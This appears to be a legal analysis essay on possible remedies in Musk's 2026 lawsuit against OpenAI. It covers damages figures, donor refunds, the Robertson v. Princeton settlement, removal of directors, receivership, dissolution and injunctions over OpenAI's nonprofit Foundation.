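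Wazzan took the stand on May 18 as the first witness on remedies, while the jury deliberated on liability. The judge questioned him herself. He could not confirm how many investments Musk had made or how many had succeeded, according to AIChief's *Musk Taps C. Paul Wazzan for Damage Assessment*, a digest of reporting by The Verge. Those numbers mattered to his method, because Musk's large stake in one AI company is weak evidence of what a typical early contribution earns him. An hour into the testimony, the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had a verdict, the Daily Journal reported.

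Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on the amount. She would have set it herself and had already said she was unconvinced, so she would probably have awarded far less than Wazzan proposed, even if Musk had proved everything else.

### Paying the charity with its own money

Wazzan's figures had a more basic problem after April, when Musk said that any recovery should go to the charity. Wazzan had testified at his deposition that all of the gain he calculated for OpenAI was the nonprofit's. He had not analyzed the gains of Altman, Brockman, the employees' investment vehicle or any other OpenAI defendant.

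Under the January plan, the Foundation would have transferred between $65.5 billion and $109.43 billion to Musk, out of shares then worth about $131 billion, which was an odd way to protect a charity. OpenAI told the two attorneys general that losing more than $100 billion would effectively cripple the Foundation, The American Bazaar reported. Under the April plan, the Foundation would both pay and receive the money, so an order to pay the same sum would leave its total assets unchanged.

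News reports still described the claim as up to $134 billion for the nonprofit. Local News Matters noted during the trial that nobody had yet explained how such a payment would work. By Wazzan's figures, only Microsoft's part, at most $25.06 billion, would have been new money for the Foundation.

A judge could in theory make the company pay instead. If the company gave the Foundation $65.5 billion, the Foundation would bear 26.2 percent of the cost through its own shares, for a net gain of about $48 billion. The other owners, including employees and investors who had done nothing wrong, would bear the rest. The company might also have had trouble finding the cash, since by one estimate it had $17.5 billion in cash and securities around the time of Musk's January notice. It could have issued new shares to the Foundation, but Wazzan had not calculated what the company owed.

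The problem was in the evidence, and an attorney general suing for the Foundation could avoid it because they would not need to work out Musk's contribution. The attorney general's expert could start with what each outsider or executive received, subtract what they had paid, and estimate how much of the remainder came from the breach.

### Brockman's stake and Altman's other companies

Brockman testified on May 4 that his shares were worth almost $30 billion. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked why he had not donated most of that to the Foundation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo also questioned him about a line in his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

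Brockman's journal is good evidence, but a claimant would not need it to recover his shares. He sat on the charity's board until November 2023 and owed the charity a duty of loyalty, whatever he hoped to earn. If he obtained the stake by breaching that duty, a court could make him return the profit even if he honestly believed the arrangement was good for OpenAI.

A claimant would still have to prove the breach. Charities may pay their executives reasonable compensation, and technology companies commonly pay in shares. Section 5233, California's law on self-dealing by charity directors, also protects a transaction if it was fair to the charity and if fully informed directors with no personal interest in it approved it after looking for a better arrangement. If Brockman's shares met that test, he could keep them however much they were worth. Otherwise, the judge could order him to account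 for the profit, but would consider his good faith and any benefit to the charity.

The amount could therefore be anywhere from nothing to almost $30 billion. If the judge found that a fair package for the same work would by now have been worth $10 billion, Brockman would owe the rest, almost $20 billion. He could fairly object that he helped bring about the success that made the shares so valuable. Under section 51 he would ordinarily get no credit for that work, though a judge might make an exception after so many years of it.

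How much Altman could be made to hand back depends on his interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers valued those interests at more than $1.65 billion, but that is the value of what he owned, not the profit from a wrong. Suppose he bought shares in a supplier for $20 million, and their value rose from $300 million the day before OpenAI signed a contract with it to $500 million the day after. The contract could account for at most $200 million of his gain. He would owe nothing if he had disclosed the interest and stayed out of the decision, and OpenAI had received fair terms.

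The claimant would also have to decide whether Altman had wronged the company or the Foundation. If the company signed the contract, the claim may belong to the company, and the Foundation would benefit mainly through its shares. In his April notice, Musk asked for all profits from self-dealing to go to the charity, without distinguishing the company's claims from the Foundation's.

Ordinary employees are in a different position from Altman and Brockman. Most had no say in how the charity used its property and earned their shares by working, so a court would have little reason to take those shares. One such employee is Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who joined as an intern in 2017 and testified that his equity was worth more than $10 million.

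### How much of Microsoft's gain came from a breach?

Microsoft owed the charity no duty of loyalty. To hold it liable for someone else's breach of duty under California law, a claimant must prove that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and substantially assisted it. The judge found enough evidence of knowledge to go to a jury. She dismissed Musk's separate claim that Microsoft was unjustly enriched, because it had received no direct benefit from him.

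The parties disagreed about what Microsoft would owe if it had knowingly helped. Microsoft said Wazzan should have separated the gains caused by Microsoft's conduct from those caused by OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in her pretrial order, because someone who aids a breach is liable for the breach itself. She relied on *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a California appeal in which investors had bought stock in a company whose founders had violated their duties to the claimant. The appeal court held that the investors could be required to give up the increase in their assets. Gonzalez Rogers left the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm.

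That ruling would help any claimant, but it does not justify Wazzan's figure. The defendants called his sum for Microsoft double counting, and the judge said she could deal with that after trial. It is not quite double counting, since Microsoft's shares are separate from the Foundation's. The stronger objection is that he multiplied Microsoft's gain by the percentage of the company that the nonprofit owned. That percentage has no obvious connection with how much of Microsoft's gain resulted from a breach.

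To choose a better percentage, a court would have to say exactly what the breach was. Suppose an investor paid $10 billion for a stake worth $12 billion, and the stake later grew to $100 billion. If the charity should have refused to sell, the investor's gain is $90 billion. If the charity should only have charged the full price, the investor got one-sixth of the stake without paying for it, and that sixth is now worth about $17 billion.

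OpenAI's evidence at trial supported the smaller measure. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that a subsidiary larger than its parent was not exceptional. If so, setting up a for-profit arm and selling part of it was not wrong in itself, and a claimant would have to point to something unfair in the terms. Musk answered that OpenAI's own commitments ruled out the conversion, whatever other charities do.

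Microsoft would also want credit for its own contribution. Its stake was worth around $135 billion in October 2025, and it had invested $13 billion, so its gain was at most about $122 billion, not counting anything it earned from OpenAI's technology. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI needed "giant data centers, full of very expensive computers", and that most people at Microsoft were skeptical of OpenAI's claims, AM 870 The Answer reported. Microsoft took a real risk, but the charity's early research helped make the investment valuable, and under section 51 a knowing participant bears the burden of any doubt about how to divide the gain. If a court attributed a tenth of the gain to the breach, Microsoft would owe about $12 billion, slightly less than Wazzan's lowest figure.

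### What could the Foundation buy with the money?

Even $25 billion would not let the Foundation build a rival to OpenAI, which raised almost five times as much in a single funding round in March 2026 and has promised to spend far more on computing. The Foundation would have to fund other things instead, such as outside research, independent tests of new models, or computing time for academics.

The Foundation could also hire people to check the company's work. If it received $13.3 billion from Microsoft and spent 5 percent of that each year, it would have an annual budget of $665 million. That would pay 500 engineers and researchers $1 million each and leave $165 million for computing. The Safety and Security Committee could then rely on its own experts, rather than the company's staff, to tell it whether a model was ready.

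Cash from Microsoft would keep its value if a safety delay hurt the business, unlike more shares in the company. Taking profits from executives could also change their incentives, since someone with $30 billion at stake has a strong personal reason to dislike delay. It might also discourage the founders of other charities from trying something similar.

But the Foundation does not need a court award to pay for its own safety staff. Its board could decide now to sell about a third of 1 percent of its shares each year, which would raise the same $665 million.

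## What could a donor recover?

A gift to charity is normally final once the charity accepts it, so a donor cannot demand a refund just because he dislikes what the charity does later. The law makes exceptions for a donor who attached terms to the gift, kept a right to have it back, or gave because the charity deceived him. The remedy depends on the exception, and often the donor personally receives nothing.

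### Gifts with terms attached

A restriction limits how a charity may use a gift. Suppose a donor signs an agreement that her $1 million will pay only for cancer research, and the hospital spends it on a parking garage. A court can order the hospital to put $1 million into cancer research. Lawyers call an order to do what was agreed "specific performance", and the UCLA donor sought one in the dispute over the professorship. Damages paid to the hospital's donor would be harder to justify, since she would have been no richer if the hospital had kept its word.

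A donor can usually get the gift itself back only if the agreement clearly requires the charity to return the money when it breaks a condition. Judges read unclear wording as a restriction rather than a condition, because they dislike taking property away from charities. The agreement can also name another charity to receive the money, as UCLA's did.

Musk had no such agreement, but a California statute might have served in its place. Section 17510.8 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a charity that accepts a contribution to use it for the declared purposes for which it solicited the money. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that the two sides filed briefs during the trial on whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations. Musk argued that OpenAI had solicited the donations and then misused them.

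Musk might not have gained much by winning that argument. OpenAI had evidence that it had spent the donations on AI research, which was at least part of the declared purpose. If a judge decided that the purpose also included keeping the research open, the judge would most naturally order OpenAI to spend another $38 million on open research.

### Gifts obtained by deceit

A donor can cancel a gift and recover it if the charity lied to get it. The donor must show that they relied on the lie, and a broken promise is not enough unless the person who made it never meant to keep it. The donor can instead claim damages for what the lie cost them, which for a cash gift usually comes to about the same amount. If the deceit was deliberate, a jury may add punitive damages.

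Musk's fraud claim was the most natural way for him to recover money himself, but it might not have covered all $38 million. If OpenAI's founders meant what they said in 2015 and changed their minds in late 2017, only the later donations could have resulted from deceit, and those were mostly rent. If Musk paid his $12.7 million of rent evenly over four years, he paid about $9 million of it after the fall of 2017.

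Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled out punitive damages because Musk was not seeking compensatory damages, which repay a claimant's loss, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). Musk then dropped his claims of fraud and constructive fraud, which does not require intent to deceive, before they reached the jury. He said he wanted to "streamline the case" and focus on the claims closest to his goal of holding OpenAI to its mission.

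### What $38 million could become

A donor who cancels a gift can ask for interest, since the charity has had the use of the money. California's constitution sets a default rate of 7 percent a year, which courts commonly apply to claims not based on a contract. Musk's donations other than rent came to about $25.3 million. In the table, interest on those donations runs from January 1, 2017, and interest on the rent from September 2018, which are the assumed average payment dates. Both run to the verdict in May 2026.

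| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Return of the sum | $38 million |
| Return with simple interest at 7 percent | About $61 million |
| Return with interest compounded yearly at 7 percent | About $69 million |
| Share of the company in proportion to the money contributed | About $240 million to $2.5 billion, depending on which investors count |
| Wazzan's share of the Foundation's growth | $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion |

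A refund puts the donor roughly where he would have been if he had never given. Because a charity's donors are not entitled to any of its profits, a share of the growth would leave him far better off than if OpenAI had kept every promise.

The rule that disgorgement does not depend on the claimant's loss is a good answer to this when the defendant is an executive who made a fortune by breaking a duty, but a much weaker one when it is the Foundation, whose gains already belonged to charity.

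### How Musk changed who would be paid

Musk asked for the gains for himself in his notice of January 16, 2026, and for the charity in his notice of April 7.

Musk justified the new requests by saying they were "strictly tied to his purpose in bringing this lawsuit", which was to keep private interests from taking over a public charity. One of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told the Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the complaint from the start.

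OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush". The parties had spent months preparing for a trial about payment to Musk, and the judge had ruled on evidence and experts on that basis. OpenAI also described the filing as part of a planned press campaign. The Journal had Toberoff's comments within minutes, and Musk posted the article to his more than 200 million followers on X. *Musk, OpenAI battle over remedy claims in forthcoming US trial* (Swift, 2026) reports that Musk responded in another filing that his requests were not novel and did not prejudice anyone.

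Musk had a point about the injunctions. He had said in January that he planned to seek "appropriate equitable relief" after the trial, though he refused to give details when OpenAI asked. His position on the money was weaker, because he had written in the January notice that "Mr. Musk is now entitled to disgorge" the gains, which is hard to reconcile with Toberoff's account.

At a hearing on April 17, the judge criticized both sides' "constantly shifting" positions and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted, according to *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026). She also had "significant reservations" about his pledge to take no personal benefit. *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (MLex, 2026) reported that she ordered him to file a sworn waiver of any award to himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. He replied that he "irrevocably commits" to those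 terms, according to *Musk 'irrevocably' commits not to pocket OpenAI, Microsoft disgorgement billions* (Swift, 2026).

### Was Musk still an injured party?

A federal court hears only claimants who have personally suffered a concrete injury, and it can grant them only relief that would help repair that injury. In January, the remedy Musk sought matched the injury he alleged, because he said OpenAI had misused his money and he asked for what that money had earned.

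After April 7, Musk still claimed a personal injury but wanted the payment to go to someone else. Returning his $38 million to the charitable purpose he gave it for could still have repaired that injury. It is harder to argue that handing over Microsoft's profits would have done so, because he had never owned or donated that money.

The change did more damage to his unjust enrichment claim, because the Foundation was one of the defendants. Once Musk said the Foundation should have the money, it was difficult to say what the Foundation was wrongly keeping from him.

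Musk may have expected the change to help him with the jury. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) noted that most jurors would know he was the richest man in the world and might prefer a request that did not make him richer.

Musk's waiver covered awards of money, but he could still have benefited commercially from the lawsuit. If the court had removed Altman or unwound the 2025 recapitalization, xAI would have faced a weaker competitor even if Musk received no payment. In a March 2026 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and said that his credibility and potential financial incentives were directly at issue.

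### What the Robertsons won from Princeton

*Robertson v. Princeton*, one of the best-known American donor lawsuits, settled before trial after six years. Marie Robertson had given $35 million in 1961 to prepare graduate students at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School for government service. Her children accused Princeton of spending the money on other things and of sending too few graduates into government.

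Robertson had put the gift in a separate foundation instead of giving it directly to the university. This gave her family a right to sue that donors of restricted gifts ordinarily lack, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out. The foundation's assets had grown to more than $900 million by June 2008 but were probably closer to $700 million after that fall's financial crisis, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*.

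Under the December 2008 settlement, the foundation dissolved and Princeton took sole control of its assets, but Princeton still had to use them for the graduate program. The family could choose a new charitable foundation to prepare students for government service. According to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the new foundation would receive $50 million over seven years, starting in 2012. Another $40 million would repay the Banbury Fund, a Robertson family foundation that had paid for the lawsuit.

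No money went to the Robertsons personally. Their lead lawyer, Ron Malone, said that "nobody has ever before returned $100 million to a donor", in a news report reposted by the blog Informative Arena (2008). He reached that total by adding interest to the two payments. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) explained that the legal fees would come out of the Robertson Foundation's own funds, which meant that Marie Robertson's gift paid for the lawsuit over how Princeton had used it.

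The new foundation's $50 million was about 7 percent of a $700 million endowment. Princeton's legal costs also exceeded $40 million, so the two sides together spent more on the dispute than the new foundation received. The family got an independent charity with much the same purpose as the original gift, and Princeton no longer had to share control of the rest of the endowment.

### Would damages help OpenAI's mission?

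If Musk had won damages for himself, the Foundation would probably have paid most of them, because it was the only organization he was suing for fraud or breach of charitable trust. The other defendants to those claims were Altman and Brockman.

The Foundation could easily afford a refund, which with simple interest would come to about 0.03 percent of the value of its shares. Wazzan's highest figure would have taken more than half of the shares. Musk could have spent the money on anything, including xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A charity set up to develop AI for everyone's benefit might then have helped finance a for-profit competitor. Musk could also have given the money to AI safety research, but an ordinary award of damages would not have required him to.

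The Robertson settlement suggests a better recipient, an independent charity. OpenAI and a donor could agree to send the money to one that funds AI safety research or tests new models. The money would serve a purpose close to the donor's original one, and none of it would go to a competitor. The attorney general would have to take part if the agreement changed the terms of a charitable trust. The money would still leave the Foundation, so the mission would gain only if the new charity used it better than the Foundation would have.

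### The case for making charities pay

Supporters of donor lawsuits reply that a case's effect on other charities matters more than the payment. If a charity can raise money on a promise and then break it without consequence, others may do the same, and donors may stop giving. After the verdict, Musk warned that a precedent allowing people to "loot charities" would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. William Robertson, Marie's son, called his family's settlement a "message to nonprofit organizations of all kinds". Blank Rome's *Princeton–Robertson Case Teaches Lessons to University Development Officers* describes an Associated Press story reporting that nonprofits across the country had followed the case as a cautionary tale.

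A simple refund would be a weak deterrent. Someone who could raise $38 million on a false promise, use it to start a business worth hundreds of billions, and at worst repay $61 million would have a strong financial incentive to try. This is the best argument for awarding donors more than they gave, but it does not justify making the charity pay. If the charity paid, its beneficiaries would bear the cost while the people who decided to break the promise kept their gains. Making those people pay the charity would deter others more directly.

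Fear of lawsuits can also lead charities to make it harder for donors to sue, rather than to follow donors' wishes more closely. One lesson The Chronicle of Philanthropy drew from the Robertson case was to think twice before creating the kind of organization that had let the family sue.

Donors can protect themselves when they give, while the charity still wants their money. A donor to a new AI charity could insist on a written agreement about what the money is for and which other charity will receive it if the first one changes its mission.

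## Could a court replace the people in charge?

A refund to a donor or a payment to the Foundation would leave the same directors deciding how OpenAI develops AI. A court can also act on the directors themselves. The table lists its options from mildest to strongest.

| Order | Legal ground | Who may ask | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor, who watches the organization and reports to the court | A judge's equitable powers, section 5142, or a settlement | An attorney general, or a private claimant with standing over a breach of trust | Usually a fixed term of a few years |
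| Extra independent directors | Usually a settlement | An attorney general | As long as the settlement requires |
| Removal of named directors | Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, or section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law | In California, a director, a minimum number of members, or the attorney general; in Delaware, the corporation or a member suing for it | Immediate, and the judge may add a ban on returning |
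| A receiver, who runs the organization | Equitable powers, or section 226 of the Delaware law | An attorney general or another party to the lawsuit | Until the judge ends it |
| Dissolution | Section 284 of the Delaware law | Delaware's attorney general | Permanent |

### Eleven people and two boards

The Foundation owns a special class of the company's shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and only that board can decide to give them up. OpenAI says the Foundation's board can also replace the directors at any time. The company's board chooses the chief executive. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six of its 11 members could change the company's whole leadership in a day.

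The other shareholders have a weaker power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, explained that shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation has 22 percent, the others would need about 85 percent of the remaining votes to remove a director the Foundation supported, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

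In late 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation had announced in July that two of the nine were joining both boards: David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY.

In September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. He led research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Like Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, he can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

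OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep its mission and commercial success moving together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano's government experience and technical judgment would strengthen their oversight, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Report Card, a critics' website, wrote in October that OpenAI had done "the bare minimum" at the last minute, and that the timing looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety.

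In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 15 percent over three years. Given these views, OpenAI probably did not choose him to avoid awkward questions. He and Kolter would still need the support of four of the other nine directors to win a vote of the full board.

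His appointment also raises a small legal question. The California agreement required that, within a year, "at least one current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement, and no one who was a director then has since left the company's board to serve only on the Foundation's. OpenAI could answer that "current" means in office when the year ended, and that an outside expert better serves the requirement's purpose. Delaware's condition has no such wording, and the OpenAI Report Card accepts that the appointment met California's.

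### Watching the board or adding to it

A monitor makes no decisions for the organization. In April 2026 Musk cited the overseer of the J. Paul Getty Trust, which runs the Getty museum in Los Angeles, as an example of the relief courts can give. California's attorney general had investigated the trust's spending, including its spending on its president, Barry Munitz, who resigned in 2006 and agreed to repay $250,000. The attorney general then appointed one of his predecessors, John Van de Kamp, to oversee reforms for up to two years. The attorney general did this without suing, so the case is weak support for a court appointing a monitor at a donor's request.

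A New York judge refused to appoint a monitor for the National Rifle Association (NRA), a nonprofit gun-rights group. In February 2024, a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, had misspent its money and owed it more than $4 million. That July, Judge Joel Cohen barred LaPierre from paid positions there for ten years. Cohen thought a monitor would be expensive and disruptive, and he worried about the government intruding on a political organization's speech.

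OpenAI could make the same argument about cost and add that a monitor would need access to valuable secrets. Its argument about speech would be weaker, because political advocacy is not its main business. LaPierre had also resigned before the trial, which made further supervision less urgent, while most of the people OpenAI's critics accuse are still in office.

California already has some of the oversight a monitor would provide. Under its agreement with OpenAI, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and must pay for experts to review the proposal. A monitor could also read internal documents and interview staff throughout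 the year, without first agreeing on an agenda with OpenAI.

Judges rarely add directors to a functioning board. California law lets them appoint a provisional director to break a tie on an evenly divided board, but the Foundation has an odd number of directors and no known deadlock. Attorneys general usually get new directors by negotiation, as they did in October 2025.

Attorneys general could ask for more separation between the boards next time. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and two serve only the Foundation. Adding enough separate directors to outnumber the nine would take eight new people and make a board of 19. If four of the nine left the company's board instead, six of the 11 would be separate directors, and the Foundation wouldn't have to recruit anyone. An attorney general could propose this without accusing any director of misconduct. Those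 four would not be fully independent, though, because they would be judging decisions they had recently helped to make.

### Removing Altman

Under California's Corporations Code section 5223, a court may remove a director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority, or breach of the duties that the code imposes on directors, including duties of care and rules against self-dealing. The court may also bar the director from re-election for a period it chooses. A fellow director, a minimum number of the corporation's members (20 are always enough), or the attorney general can bring the case. The attorney general must receive notice of any case brought by someone else.

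OpenAI pointed out that Musk was none of these, and that California's attorney general had brought both of the cases he cited. In the Wounded Warriors Support Group case (2018), a court removed the directors of a veterans' charity and appointed a receiver after a jury verdict. In the Help Hospitalized Veterans case (2013), directors lost their positions under a settlement. Both cases show that removal is an available remedy for misconduct at a charity, but neither supports a donor's request for it.

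In April 2025, the attorney general refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Musk's best reply would be that section 5142 lets a claimant "otherwise remedy" a breach, and that this wording is broad enough to include removal. But a judge who agreed would have to explain why the legislature listed the people who may seek a director's removal if a donor who isn't on the list could do so under another section. Trust law lets the creator of a trust seek a trustee's removal, but the trustee of Musk's alleged gift was the Foundation, not Altman. Removing the Foundation as trustee would only transfer whatever remained of the $38 million to someone else.

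Any claimant would have to prove misconduct, and the known conflicts of interest would not be enough on their own. The OpenAI Report Card highlighted OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, made about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, all had shares in Cerebras. Taylor also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

Owning those shares is not a ground for removal. A claimant would need evidence that, for example, a director hid an interest or pushed through terms that were bad for the charity. OpenAI classifies every Foundation director it listed in June 2026 except Altman as independent. It strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline after November 2023, according to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

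Section 5223 applies only to directors, so using it to remove Altman from the Foundation's board would leave him as the company's chief executive. Brockman left the charity's board in 2023, so the section would not apply to him. A judge could try to bar both men from office with an injunction, but the company's board can dismiss its officers without proving any breach of duty. An attorney general who wanted to remove them might do better to focus on who sits on the Foundation's board.

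### Delaware law or California law?

Delaware law normally governs the Foundation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties, because the Foundation was incorporated there. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in 2025, arguing in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* that this rule did not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI declined to debate the point while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general.

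The California agreement did not settle the question either. It describes the directors' duties as arising under Delaware law. But it also cites the attorney general's power to supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and it sends disputes about the agreement to a court in San Francisco.

The choice of law could decide a removal case. Under Delaware's section 225, a court must already have ruled that the director breached the duty of loyalty, or convicted the director of a felony connected with the job. A judge must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. A judge applying California law might remove a director for carelessness, such as voting to release a model without reading the safety report, but carelessness would not be enough under section 225.

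Gonzalez Rogers's reasons for applying section 5142 to OpenAI apply less well to removing directors, because who may serve as a director is central to a corporation's internal affairs. In a dispute over removal alone, OpenAI would have a good chance of persuading the court to apply Delaware law.

Section 225 does not mention Delaware's attorney general, but she could still act for the public by asking the state's Court of Chancery to use its general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain quotes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". A joint effort by the Delaware and California attorneys general would be safer than a California lawsuit that relied only on section 5223.

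### A receiver for the Foundation

A receiver takes over an organization's powers and answers to the judge. Courts usually appoint one when the people in charge are taking or wasting its property and nobody inside can be trusted to stop them. In Delaware, a judge can also appoint a similar official, called a custodian, if the directors are deadlocked or the corporation has abandoned its business without winding itself up.

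OpenAI's critics would have difficulty showing that the Foundation abandoned its business when it moved its research into a for-profit arm. The Foundation has not stopped operating, since it makes grants, has an active board, and controls the company.

A judge could appoint a receiver for the Foundation instead of the company. The receiver would control the Foundation's Class N shares and could use them to replace the company's board. The judge could also limit the receiver's job to choosing a new Foundation board, which would then take over. A few months of receivership at the Foundation would be far less disruptive than having a court official run one of the world's largest AI developers, but a judge would still want strong evidence of misconduct before ordering it.

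### Dissolution, and where the money would go

In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, accusing it of serving Trump's business and political interests. That December the foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision. A judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million for letting his 2016 campaign direct the use of charitable money. The payment and the foundation's remaining assets, about $1.8 million, went to eight charities.

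New York also asked to dissolve the NRA, but Cohen dismissed that request in 2022, before the trial. He accepted that the allegations were serious, but they mostly concerned executives enriching themselves, and the state could pursue those executives without closing an organization with millions of members. OpenAI could make a similar argument against dissolution. The Trump Foundation, by contrast, was small and did not oppose its dissolution.

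New York could seek to dissolve the NRA, which has its headquarters in Virginia, because New York had chartered it. The Foundation is chartered in Delaware, so a case to dissolve it would belong there. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers.

The Foundation's assets would have to stay in charity. When a charitable gift can no longer achieve its purpose, a judge can redirect it to the nearest workable purpose under a rule called cy pres (old legal French for "as near as possible"). An 1867 Massachusetts case involved money a man had left to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery ended before the trustees had spent the money, so the court redirected it to help people who had been enslaved.

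A judge cannot use cy pres to change a charity's purpose just because another seems better. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charity in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco, and their value rose enormously after her death. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties. In 1986 a California judge refused to allow this, because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin. A new local foundation took over the fund.

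A judge would have little reason to change the Foundation's purpose, because it is still possible to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit, or to fund research with that aim. But the judge could give the Foundation's assets to a charity more willing to pursue that purpose. California's supreme court approved a similar transfer in 1953. The members of a Los Angeles pioneer society had voted to dissolve it and share out its property, and the courts transferred the property to a historical society instead.

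The 2025 petition asked for the Foundation's assets to go to charities fully independent of OpenAI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had also asked California's attorney general to seek dissolution if an investigation justified it. OpenAI replied that the pioneer society's case was different because OpenAI's charity had received fair value for its assets. Even if the charity did receive fair value, that does not show that the present directors are using those assets properly.

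The Foundation had $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quoted a New York Times report. Transferring that sum would mean moving about 44,000 times what the eight charities received in the Trump case. Few charities could manage that much money, so a judge might have to create a new one.

Before dissolving the Foundation, the judge would also have to make sure that another charity could hold its Class N shares with the same voting rights, because the California agreement ties control of the company to the Foundation's own ownership of those shares. Otherwise the new charity might receive valuable ordinary shares without the power to appoint the company's board.

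### Finding people to take over

A court has no staff of AI experts to choose directors from, but it could ask OpenAI and the attorney general to nominate candidates, require each candidate to disclose investments and past jobs, and hear objections. Federal judges already use a similar process to appoint special masters, the outside experts who help them with complicated cases.

A court would have difficulty finding new directors who are both knowledgeable and independent. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for OpenAI or a rival, or own shares in one of them. The judge could require new directors to sell those shares and stay out of decisions about former employers. A claimant like Musk, who has a competing AI business, should have little influence over who is chosen.

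Academic and government researchers may have fewer financial ties, but recruiting them has drawbacks. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all the center's model evaluations because of his new role as an OpenAI director. The government has therefore lost his help in testing other companies' models as well as OpenAI's.

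Besides directors with technical training, the new board would need people who understand charity law, finance and security, and who could tell when managers were avoiding a question. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside consultants. It also recommended that the Foundation have a chief executive independent of the company.

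### The new board's first day

A new majority on the Foundation's board could immediately replace the company's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss Altman. Waiting might be wiser, since the board that dismissed him in November 2023 took him back within days, after almost all the staff had supported him.

The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The new directors could start by using this power, which the present board also has, to ask for a team of engineers to work for the Safety and Security Committee and for access to the models they needed to examine.

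New directors could also block some of the company's decisions, including a sale of its material assets, a change to its stated mission, or the creation of new shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights do not cover most business decisions. If the company wanted to raise another $100 billion by selling ordinary shares without that vote, the Foundation could stop it only by persuading the company's directors or replacing them.

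## Could a court order a company to put safety first?

An injunction would bind OpenAI no matter who was in charge, whereas new directors could resign or change their minds. Musk requested a permanent injunction that would have required OpenAI to put safety first in development, do open research and benefit humanity broadly. The court would have supervised its future releases and deals. Musk argued that OpenAI had made these commitments to the public "as the price of the public's trust and tax subsidies".

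Even if Judge Gonzalez Rogers had liked the idea, she would have had difficulty writing the order.

### What an injunction has to spell out

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state why it was issued, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. The description must be in the order itself, so a judge could not simply tell OpenAI to obey its 2018 charter.

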